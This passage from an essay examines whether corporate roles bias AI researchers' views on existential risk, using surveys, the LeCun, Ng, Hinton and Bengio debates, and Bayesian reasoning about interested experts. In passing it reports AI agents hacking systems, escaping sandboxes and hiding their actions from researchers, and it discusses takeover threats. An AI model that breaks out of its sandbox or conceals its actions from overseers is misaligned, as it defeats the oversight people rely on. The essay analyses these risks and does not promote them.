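Responses to the other statements don't consistently support the critics either. Industry respondents were more inclined than academics to see future AI as just a tool, but less inclined to call AGI too distant or to rely on the off switch. They also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, although companies trying to move quickly have an obvious interest in believing that it does. With 14 people, these differences are weak evidence by themselves.

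### Interviews at the leading companies

If corporate roles shape researchers' views on existential risk, the effect should be easiest to see at the companies with the most at stake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

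The interviews were about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs ever better AI until the process no longer needs people. The academics were more skeptical of this than the researchers at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and at least four of the academics must have been among them.

The people with the most to lose from regulation took runaway progress more seriously, which is the opposite of what we would expect if corporate roles made researchers more skeptical. Inside knowledge or selection could explain this. So could an interest in hype. One start-up founder told the interviewers that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

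Someone can take runaway progress seriously without expecting extinction. They might believe that AI will improve itself very quickly and that people will remain in charge.

The sample is also small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants, and some of those contacts came from a training program for AI safety researchers. I think the interviews are good evidence that people can work at a leading AI company without being complacent, but weak evidence that working at one makes people more worried.

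The 1,171 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, point the same way, but they chose themselves.

### What an average can hide

"Industry" in these surveys includes both junior engineers at banks and founders of AI companies, though the founders have far more to lose from strict rules. Suppose a survey includes 500 people from industry, 10 of them founders or chief scientists. If their roles had lowered those ten people's estimates of existential risk from 10% to 0.1% and affected nobody else, the industry average would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, and the median would probably not change.

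Companies may also influence their researchers' views in different ways. If Meta's strategy made its researchers less worried while Anthropic's culture made its own more worried, the average level of worry across both companies could be close to academia's.

Selection can hide an effect of corporate jobs as well as create the appearance of one. Perhaps companies attract people who take AI's power unusually seriously and would otherwise put the risk at 10%. If the job then lowered their estimates to 5%, their answers would match those of academics who had always said 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. That could raise or lower the risk estimates, since people who expect more from AI may also fear it more.

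Non-response is a particular problem for this comparison. In random samples of the people Grace and colleagues had contacted, industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who responded as among those who didn't. Suppose that 40 of every 100 industry researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and that 12% of those 40 respond, compared with 7% of the other 60. About 5 worried researchers and 4 unworried ones would respond, so the survey's industry median would be 5% or higher even though the true median was lower.

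Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people, so the survey didn't mainly attract enthusiasts for the subject. But that figure combines all respondents, so it could hide a difference confined to industry.

### How large an effect is still possible

If industry and academic respondents were otherwise alike, the 2023 survey rules out a large effect of corporate jobs on the typical industry researcher's estimate. In the whole sample, 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If corporate jobs had cut the estimates of a similar group by half or more, at least 62% of that group would have answered below 5%, and so the group's median would have been below 5%. The actual industry median was at least 5%.

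An effect the size of the one in the debating experiment would turn an estimate of 5% into about 4.4%, which most people would still round to 5%. The surveys could therefore easily miss the small bias that the experiments make plausible.

Critics who attribute LeCun's and Ng's views to their corporate roles have to argue that the effect is much stronger for people at the top. That is possible, since they have more money and reputation at stake and more often have to defend their companies in public. Seniority by itself doesn't seem to make researchers much less worried. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field.

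Grace and colleagues don't divide these senior researchers by employer, however, so we can't tell from their results whether those at companies worry less than those at universities. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. A better test would be to ask founders and chief scientists for their estimates anonymously and compare them with those of equally distinguished professors who have no stake in an AI company, though there may not be many such professors left.

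## Explanations other than employment

Researchers in companies and universities hold a similar range of views on existential risk, so most of the disagreement among them must come from something other than their employers. If LeCun, Ng and Hinton had all spent their careers as professors, they would still expect different things of future machines, and they would still have had ideas, friends and reputations to protect.

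### LeCun's case for controllable machines

LeCun thinks that language models, which learn by predicting text, lack the kind of model of the physical world that lets a person predict what will happen if they push a glass off a table. Before a public debate on existential risk in Toronto on 22 June 2023, he told Rudyard Griffiths of the Canadian site The Hub that language models were missing "essential components" of human-level intelligence. He added that if they could reach that level just by getting bigger, they would be "intrinsically unsafe".

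In rough outline, the design he prefers has people give the system an objective and some guardrails, which are limits it must never cross. Before acting, the system uses its world model to predict the result of each possible action. It discards any action that would break a guardrail, then picks the remaining one that best achieves the objective. A household robot told to bring coffee quickly would reject the shortest route if it predicted knocking over a child.

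This fails if the system predicts badly or if people can't specify the limits properly. Bengio, who argued against LeCun in Toronto, told Griffiths that it is very hard to make a machine do what people intend: "We can write something, but there's going to be a mismatch." He also argued, as Hinton does, that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings.

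LeCun answers that machines will have no drive to dominate unless people build one in. He told Griffiths that evolution gave such a drive to baboons and chimpanzees but not to orangutans, and that the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to lead. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't address Bengio's concern about a machine that seeks control only because control helps with the task people gave it.

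LeCun said he had found a potential solution to the safety problem but hadn't built it, "so we don't know if it works." Moments later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested design is a weak basis for that much confidence, but he had other reasons too. He expects engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in sandboxes, and improve them gradually. If engineers can't make the systems safe, he expects them to stop, as the US government did with a project to build nuclear-powered rockets.

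### Ng's comparison with aircraft

Ng relies less on any particular design and thinks engineers will deal with AI's dangers as they develop it. 网易's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), a Chinese summary of his August 2026 podcast interview, reports that he compared AI to aircraft, which engineers have made controllable and safe enough even though nobody can control them perfectly. LeCun makes a similar comparison. Taylor quotes him as saying that worrying about human-level AI in 2023 was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

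In June 2023, Ng promised in *Existential Risk?* to talk to people who feared that AI could cause human extinction and report back. In October he wrote in The Batch that they had described a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI inadvertently wiping people out, as people have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He said he couldn't prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us.

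He is right that nobody can prove such a negative. But an aircraft maker has to show that a new plane is safe before passengers board, and calling their fears vague doesn't show that.

Engineers also made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, each of which killed hundreds of people at most. The comparison works for AI if its serious failures also start small. Concerned researchers fear that an AI system might behave well until it could succeed in taking control, which would leave engineers with no earlier failure to study.

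### Hinton's case for digital minds

Hinton starts from the fact that a neural network is a set of numbers, so identical copies can run on thousands of computers. Each copy can train on different material and calculate how its numbers should change. The computers then combine the changes and apply them to every copy, so each learns from the material all the others trained on. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to share what they learn by talking.

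In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains the argument as Hinton gave it in a talk at Cambridge that May, and puts the speed of human speech at about 39 bits a second. A network of a trillion 16-bit numbers would take about 13,000 years to transmit at that speed, but less than three minutes over a link carrying 100 billion bits a second. The link is more than two billion times faster, though the comparison overstates the computer's advantage because not all those bits are useful knowledge.

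Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that no step in Hinton's argument was credible. As Jordan tells it, Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and will get superintelligence by combining what the copies learn. Jordan's dismissal is too sweeping, since AI companies already train networks by combining what many copies learn. His doubt that this will produce superintelligence is more reasonable. Sharing lets a system learn from far more data, but that alone doesn't show that it will outthink the best people, let alone escape their control.

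LeCun already accepts that machines will surpass people, so Hinton's argument better explains why Hinton became alarmed in 2023 than why the two men still disagree.

### What later events can show

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models can't reach human-level intelligence (LeCun) | They stall, and systems with world models overtake them | They keep gaining abilities, including physical ones, without a new design |
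| Guardrails can keep a capable system safe (LeCun) | A strong system stays within its limits even when crossing them would help it | It finds ways around them that its designers didn't foresee |
| Engineers can fix the dangers as they appear (Ng) | Incidents become rarer or milder as AI improves | Fixes keep failing as AI improves, or systems hide their faults |
| Shared learning will take machines past people (Hinton) | AI overtakes experts in one field after another | More copies and more data stop helping well before that |

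In June 2023, LeCun bet that language models of the present type would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that were easier to control. Few people in this dispute make such precise forecasts. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports Amodei's warning in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That warning will be hard to prove wrong because it is both tentative and conditional.

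LeCun's bet runs until June 2028, but he looks less likely to win it than he did. Language models haven't disappeared, and he now makes an exception for mathematics and software in his claim that AI only reproduces existing knowledge. If he loses, his own argument would count against his position, because he said that language models capable of human-level intelligence would be intrinsically unsafe.

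He has also begun to sound less worried about their design. Park Ji-eun reported that in Seoul in October 2026, he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Griffiths, unless he meant only today's models, which he said are not smart enough to control humanity.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge. LeCun said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and Ma reports that they had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. But it's less clear that anyone asked them to conspire to hide their actions from the researchers, which is what struck Hinton.

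If insecure sandboxes caused the hacks, better ones should prevent them. According to Ma, OpenAI disclosed more hacks in late September, including some that happened after it had added safeguards. This is some evidence against LeCun and Ng's explanation, but the new safeguards may have been as badly designed as the old ones. According to 网易's summary of his August interview, Ng said that companies with closed models exploit isolated accidents to get regulation. That could be true and still not explain why the accidents happened.

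People in other positions interpret the incidents much as LeCun does. The security experts who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight, not panic. Jordan blamed bad engineering and said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

Hinton concluded that models need independent evaluators, and compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. Yet his latest estimate of the chance of extinction, given in October, was only 1%, so he doesn't seem to have taken the summer's incidents as strong evidence that extinction is likely.

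### Bengio's account of his own resistance

The technical arguments leave researchers a lot of room for judgment, and things other than money can influence that judgment. Bengio wrote his essay to ask how rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly about existential risk, and he used himself as an example.

Before 2019, Bengio assumed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He then read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about losing control of advanced AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't absorbed what it meant for his own career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way".

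When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. He had written papers arguing that such systems lacked the ingredients for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on his own method for supplying them. It took him a month or two to be impressed. He eventually changed his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

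Bengio says that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his work and his picture of himself as a good person. He told TIME that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He thinks people naturally avoid such questioning by "brushing aside these thoughts or finding comfort in reassuring arguments". He writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

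I would treat this as good evidence that the resistance exists, but not as a precise measure of how much it mattered. People who change their minds may blame their old opinion on personal weakness even when it was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. AI was still very limited in 2019, as Bengio says.

He wasn't purely an academic then, either. Element AI, the company he co-founded, was still in business when he read Russell's draft, though his essay doesn't mention the company. But it had been sold two years before ChatGPT appeared, and he still looked for ChatGPT's failures first.

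### Pride, friends and a life's work

Hinton, LeCun and Ng had the same reason as Bengio to resist the idea that their life's work was dangerous. Hinton came to accept it and the other two didn't, so this motive can't by itself explain who became worried. It may still have made the idea harder for all of them to accept.

LeCun also has a research program to defend. If bigger language models are enough for human-level intelligence, much of his work on world models becomes unnecessary, and so does his plan for making AI safe. When this program conflicted with Meta's spending on language models, he stuck to the program, which suggests that it influenced him more than his employer did.

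Reputation can also harden an opinion. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in The Batch, Ng wrote that he had seen people give mild warnings about AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He wrote that they then felt obliged to stay consistent with their public statements. This is plausible, but it applies equally well to skeptics. Ng himself had publicly dismissed the danger since 2015, to a large and appreciative audience.

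In the same letter he admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about policies. Jordan's comments show how such guesses go wrong. He told Cerf that the young people who resign from AI companies aren't giving up money as they claim, because they already have their stock options. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares but left Anthropic too early to own any there.

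Ng encourages people to be open about their motives, and describes himself as "strongly pro the AI community" and strongly for open source. He doesn't mention his investments in that statement, but his loyalty to the community is probably real. In 2023 he cited the Stanford professor Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority in AI just wants to build useful software and doesn't share the fear of extinction. Someone who feels close to those people may take a warning about AI as an insult to them.

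LeCun calls both Hinton and Bengio friends, so personal loyalty would have pushed him toward sharing their alarm. He blames some other people's alarm on loyalty to effective altruism. He told Forlini that the movement was "super toxic" and that its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". He also said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with the movement, but is "totally into it". Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

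Researchers' pride in their work can encourage alarm about AI as well as calm. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who argued on LeCun's side in Toronto, told Griffiths that people want to believe their work is changing the world, and that some AI researchers come to believe their own speculations too strongly. Believing that AI could end the world is one way to see work on it as important. A researcher who has already changed his mind can also take comfort in having given the warning.

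### Why these motives resemble corporate bias

Researchers protecting their life's work behave much like researchers protecting their company shares. Both look harder for flaws in worrying evidence than in reassuring evidence, and both find new arguments when the old ones weaken. Outsiders tend to attribute this behavior to salary because they can look up what a researcher earns but can't see pride.

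Corporate employment and commitment to one's own ideas also tend to go together, because companies hire prominent researchers to pursue the ideas that made them prominent. Meta gave LeCun a large laboratory, so defending his ideas also meant defending his colleagues' jobs. He would have wanted to defend his ideas anyway, but his post may have strengthened that motive. In that case, critics would be partly right that his job influenced his views, but wrong that money was the reason.

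LeCun could end a financial interest by selling his shares, but he could not get rid of pride that way. Bengio recommends that people on both sides, himself included, examine the emotions behind their certainty. He objects equally to colleagues who are sure of doom and to those who ridicule it as science fiction. To the second group, he replies that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too.

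### Skeptics in universities

Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center that studies complex systems. She told Griffiths that language models learn only from text and so miss what people learn by acting in the world, a view close to LeCun's. She also said that these systems have no desires, and that society's institutions and technologies provide layers of protection against sudden shocks.

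Mitchell's example was a newspaper report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a worker to get past a website's test for robots and lied to him. She looked into it and found that a person had guided the model with prompts and typed everything in. GPT-4 couldn't access the web. She was right about GPT-4, but that kind of reassurance is less convincing since OpenAI agents broke into a real company in July 2026. Her point about society's resilience doesn't depend on that reassurance.

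She disagreed with LeCun about policy. She was "very optimistic" about governments' attempts to regulate AI, while he warned against keeping research "under lock and key". So she made much of the same technical case without supporting the policy that suited Meta. If his job did shape his opinions, this is a small reason to look for its influence first in his policy views.

Jordan is an emeritus professor at Berkeley and works full-time at Inria, a French public research institute. He supervised Ng's doctorate, but Bengio, who is not a skeptic, also worked under him as a young researcher, so Jordan's influence probably doesn't explain Ng's skepticism. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says that talk of doom distracts from surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. AI companies would have little reason to fund that message. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist,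 has criticized those companies for years, so he is also unlikely to be trying to help them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030, which is a narrower claim than LeCun's.

Many professors advise companies or own shares in them, so a university post doesn't guarantee independence. These cases still show that researchers can be skeptics without holding a corporate role, and the company heads who warn of extinction show that such a role isn't enough to make someone a skeptic. Opinions about the risk seem to be more closely related to broader views of what AI is, like the two clusters Field found, than to employers.

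The existence of skeptics without corporate roles doesn't rule out that such roles influenced LeCun or Ng. People who have never smoked get lung cancer, yet smoking causes most cases among smokers. How much skepticism corporate roles explain depends on how common it is without them. Suppose 30 of every 100 senior professors with no company ties are skeptics, compared with 40 of every 100 otherwise similar people in corporate roles. If such roles never make anyone more worried about existential risk, about 30 of those 40 would have been skeptics anyway, and the role accounts for the other 10, or one in four. If only 4 of the 100 professors were skeptics, the role would account for about 36 of the 40, or nine in ten.

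If *p₁* is the share of skeptics among people in corporate roles and *p₀* is the share among similar people without them, the role explains a fraction (*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁* of the skepticism in the first group. Mitchell, Jordan and Bender are skeptics without such roles, so *p₀* isn't zero, but a few well-known examples aren't enough to estimate it. The surveys suggest that the two shares are close among ordinary researchers. Nobody has measured either share among people as senior as LeCun and Ng.

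## How far an expert's interests should lower trust

A senator voting on an AI bill has to decide how much weight to give LeCun's or Ng's reassurance before anyone has measured how corporate roles affect founders and chief scientists. She knows that each man had something to gain, but not whether that influenced him.

### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her election. Her motive doesn't determine whether the position is right, and neither would her courage if the position had cost her campaign money instead.

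Critics of LeCun and Ng risk committing the circumstantial ad hominem, the fallacy of dismissing a view because it serves the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who present studies showing that their pollution is within the law. The studies serve the owners' interests, but they may still be sound.

A speaker's honesty and circumstances matter when a listener is taking that person's word for something. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes such testimony from reasoning, which is equally strong whoever presents it.

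Ng reached his estimate of 1 in 10,000,000 by combining three figures. Anyone can check how he combined them, and his investments have no bearing on that. But the figures are his own judgments, and a reader who accepts "less than 1 in 100" is trusting him, so his stake in AI Fund is relevant to those judgments.

An expert's interests can matter even to a reader who checks every step, because an expert can leave out inconvenient evidence without making an error. The best protection is to read someone who disagrees. Ng's statement left out a route to disaster that Bengio's described, so a senator would learn more about the gaps in Ng's statement from Bengio's than from a list of Ng's shares.

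### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts when she can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests a very similar list of questions to policymakers.

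A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but she may be able to see who answers objections. Goldman treats this as a sign of expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can fake it. LeCun does poorly on this test because his reply to Bengio doesn't cover machines that seek control just to complete a task. Hinton does no better when he doesn't explain why digital minds that share knowledge efficiently would escape human control.

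Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. More precisely, if expert X believes a claim, agreement from expert Y adds evidence only when

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

Bengio's agreement with Hinton adds some evidence that the danger is real, because Bengio had reasons of his own, including Stuart Russell's book and his own tests of ChatGPT. It adds less than a stranger's agreement would, because the two men are friends. If Bengio had been 80% likely to come to share Hinton's alarm whether or not the danger was real, his agreement would add no evidence, even though he wasn't certain to agree.

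The AI Impacts survey is better evidence of this kind because its respondents answered separately, though they read many of the same papers. Their median estimate was 5%, which is much closer to Hinton's recent figures than to Ng's. That counts against calling the risk negligible, but the question's wording may have raised their estimates.

Credentials barely help readers decide which expert to trust about existential risk. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but winning a prize doesn't show that someone can forecast whether people will stay in control of machines.

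Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a layperson who has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, and no such evidence about the other, may favor the other if she has nothing else to go on. Those conditions don't hold here, because the evidence that Meta biased LeCun is circumstantial, Hinton and Bengio have interests too, and a layperson has the other four kinds of evidence.

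Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly detect it. Researchers might, for example, habitually overstate their results to attract funding. Nearly everyone in AI benefits if the public thinks AI is important, which is a small reason to discount alarm from AI researchers, whoever employs them.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, only an expert could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. A layperson can therefore verify an expert's skill without having it.

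Hinton, LeCun and Ng have an unimpressive record of predicting how fast AI would improve. All three once expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. Hinton and LeCun have since shortened their forecasts a great deal, and Ng's from 2015 looks far too long. These errors are a reason to distrust reassurance that relies on human-level AI being far off, but they are little help in judging who is right about control.

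### The arithmetic of discounting

Bayes' rule describes how much a listener should change her mind when an expert makes a claim. She should multiply her odds that the claim is true by the chance that the expert would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks existential risk is equally likely to be low or high. A disinterested expert says "low" with probability 0.9 if the risk is low and 0.3 if it is high. Hearing the expert say "low" multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so they become three to one and her belief that the risk is low rises from 50% to 75%.

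Now suppose a company pays the expert to be reassuring, and he says "low" with probability 0.99 if the risk is low and 0.8 if it is high. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.24. The table shows the result for each expert and each statement, using these invented numbers.

| Expert | Statement | Chance he says it if risk is low | Chance he says it if risk is high | Listener's belief afterward |
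| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinterested | "Low" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% low |
| Disinterested | "High" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 88% high |
| Paid to reassure | "Low" | 0.99 | 0.80 | 55% low |
| Paid to reassure | "High" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 95% high |

The paid expert's reassurance is still weak evidence of low risk. Discounting it moves the listener back toward the 50% she started with, but never past it. Even if he would say "low" in every circumstance, she should end up at exactly 50%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be dangerous because LeCun worked for Meta.

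She also needn't start at 50%. If she already had good reasons to put the chance of low risk at 90%, the disinterested expert's view would raise it to 96% and the paid expert's would raise it to 92%. Ignoring the paid expert would leave it at 90%.

An expert's reassurance would be evidence of danger only if the expert were *more* likely to give it when the danger was real. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. Wishful thinking doesn't qualify, and neither does a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, since it is right half the time. A company that began paying for reassurance only after its own scientists had found something alarming might qualify, and the tobacco industry came close. But LeCun was already dismissing the danger in 2016, and nobody has shown that Meta was privately alarmed.

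The table also shows why a statement against interest carries extra weight. A warning from the paid expert raises the probability that the risk is high to 95%, more than the same warning from the disinterested expert, because the paid expert would almost never give it if the risk were low. His warning is more credible as testimony, but, as with Klement's politician, the argument behind it is no stronger.

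Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, described research findings to economists and a sample of the American public, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how this changed their trust. They estimated that a conflict reduces a paper's effect on a reader's beliefs by 39% on average. Applying this discount to the example would leave the listener at about 65% rather than 55%, so the discount invented for the example is larger than the one respondents applied.

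The size of the payment mattered surprisingly little. Trust fell by 44% when an author had received $1 million and by 37% when the fee was $10,000. Barrios and colleagues think this fits unconscious bias better than the idea that researchers sell their conclusions. They also found that trust fell by only 13% when a scholar had a history of publishing on one side of a question. If pride biases people about as much as money does, readers make too little allowance for a researcher's stake in their reputation, whether the researcher is Hinton, LeCun or Ng.

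### Which way the interest ran

To use the table on a real statement, a listener has to ask what the speaker stood to gain at the time.

When Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, he worked for Google and thought such talk could hurt the company. His remark was therefore a statement against interest, though a very mild one. He made stronger warnings in May, after he had left. He had much less to lose by then, so these warnings deserve roughly as much weight as those of a disinterested expert. His investment in Cohere would give him a reason to play down the risk, which makes his warnings slightly more credible, but the attention they bring him makes them slightly less credible.

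LeCun's reassurances from 2023 and 2024 most resemble the paid expert's. Meta was releasing open-weight models and wanted to keep doing so, and he had helped set that policy. Someone relying on his word alone should have changed their mind only a little. What he said in 2016 should be discounted less, because Facebook then had little reason to care. But he was judging the AI of 2016, so that statement is also more out of date.

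Ng's role at AI Fund gives him some reason to reassure people, so his reassurances deserve somewhat less trust, though the reduction should probably be smaller than for LeCun at Meta. But Ng has also said things that didn't serve his business interests, such as his prediction about robots and jobs and his request for rules on applications of AI. These statements suggest that he doesn't only say what benefits him financially, although neither is about extinction.

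### If warnings also pay

The reasoning above assumes that companies benefit when the public is calm about AI, but Ng thinks many of them benefit when people fear it. If Ng is right, the expert in the last row of the table may be doing what his employer wants, and his warning no longer deserves extra trust.

A small suspicion that the expert wants to alarm people makes his warning much less convincing. Suppose the listener is 80% sure that he has an interest in reassuring people, but thinks there is a 20% chance that he has an equally strong interest in alarming them. An expert with an interest in alarming people would say "high" with probability 0.99 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. His warning then raises her probability that the risk is high to about 68%, rather than the 95% it would reach if she were certain he had an interest in reassuring people. If she thinks the two interests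 are equally likely, a warning raises her probability to just under 60%, and a reassurance lowers it by the same amount.

A listener who believes that warnings about AI are good for AI companies' business should give less weight to what Hinton said in March 2023, since on Ng's theory it may have helped Google lobby for rules that would hurt smaller rivals. The same listener should give more weight to LeCun and Ng, because if fear helps sell AI, LeCun passed up a chance to advertise Meta's models as frighteningly powerful, and Ng's reassurances don't help Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

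Either assumption is defensible, but the listener has to choose one before hearing what the expert says. Otherwise she can treat every warning as brave and dismiss every reassurance as self-interested, or do the reverse.

### Disclosure

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Disclosure is the usual remedy and is meant to let listeners make allowances.

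Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, in which 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggested value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when the guess was too high. Estimators learned of this conflict of interest in half of the cases where it existed.

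The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average error rose from $5.14 with a hidden conflict to $6.69 with a disclosed one, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, although that drop was only marginally significant.

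Cain suggests that disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate more because they want to compensate for the skepticism they expect, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a second experiment, on house prices, disclosure again increased exaggeration, raising the average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000.

Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price experiment and also found that disclosure made advisers more biased. She found little effect on the estimates, but when she pooled her data with the original study's, the people receiving advice were financially worse off with disclosure. The finding that disclosure makes advisers more biased therefore seems fairly solid, more so than the finding that it harms the people they advise.

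Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that listeners in those studies could easily catch an adviser lying, and in one study could automatically punish him. Cain is defending his own work, but the point matters for AI because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against the contents of a jar, and a biased expert may sincerely believe what he says.

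Disclosure would have added nothing in LeCun's case, because his job at Meta was well known. It would have been more useful at the Senate forum, where Ng described students who avoided AI but didn't mention his stake in Kira Learning. Even if he had, the senators would have had to guess how much to discount his story.

### Selling the stake

An expert can instead give up the interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, tried to do this in 2024. The center co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools. Gorrell (2024) pointed out in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* that Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the kind of auditing data the bill would require, in which case Hendrycks could profit from the alarm he was helping to spread.

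On 25 July 2024, Gray Swan (2024) denied that it was or would become an auditing company. It also announced that, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, Hendrycks had "decided to divest his entire financial stake" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reported that he had promised the same on X.

Those statements show intent but don't prove that the transfer was completed. Scott Alexander later wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Hendrycks "gave away" about $20 million in shares. The sum is uncertain because Alexander is sympathetic to Hendrycks and a young private company has no market price. Hendrycks has taken similar care with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Time, he advises it for $1 a year and says he owns no shares in it.

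If Hendrycks did give up his stake in Gray Swan, he lost a direct way to profit from the bill and still supported it, which is good evidence that he wasn't supporting it for the company's sake. The center had already published its sentence on extinction a year before the dispute. But he kept his job at a nonprofit whose purpose depends on the danger being real, and giving up the stake couldn't remove that interest or the interest he had in his reputation.

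Divestment also can't undo a bias that has already shaped someone's beliefs. The mock litigants formed their distorted view of the case while reading it, and taking away their bonus afterward wouldn't have made them reread it. If Ng sold his share of AI Fund and repeated his past claims, a listener should trust him a little more, mainly because he would have less reason to resist new evidence.

### Dated predictions

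Asking experts for predictions with a date and a probability saves outsiders from guessing at their motives and gives them the kind of track record that Goldman recommends. A biased expert can still skew his forecast, but doing so will hurt his record when the date arrives.

The questions must be ones the experts would answer differently. LeCun attributes the attack on Hugging Face to leaky sandboxes, so he should expect well-built ones to hold. Neither he nor Hinton has made a forecast about this, but suppose LeCun gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent will break out of a sandbox that outside experts have certified as secure, and Hinton gave 70%. A listener who had trusted them equally should then favor Hinton's view of such systems by seven to one if a breakout happens (0.7/0.1), and LeCun's by three to one if it doesn't (0.9/0.3).

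LeCun's bet that today's kind of language model will disappear by June 2028 is nearly testable, but he would have to say how confident he is and what would count as disappearing. Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk within ten years has a date, but it is nearly useless as a test. Someone who put the risk at 1% would also expect humanity to survive the decade, and if it didn't, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

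Experts might also choose easy questions if they wrote their own, so it would be better for opponents to write the questions together. Even then, someone could forecast sandbox failures well for years and be wrong about extinction, which depends on what much stronger systems would do. The senator would have to decide how far skill at the smaller questions carries over to predicting extinction.
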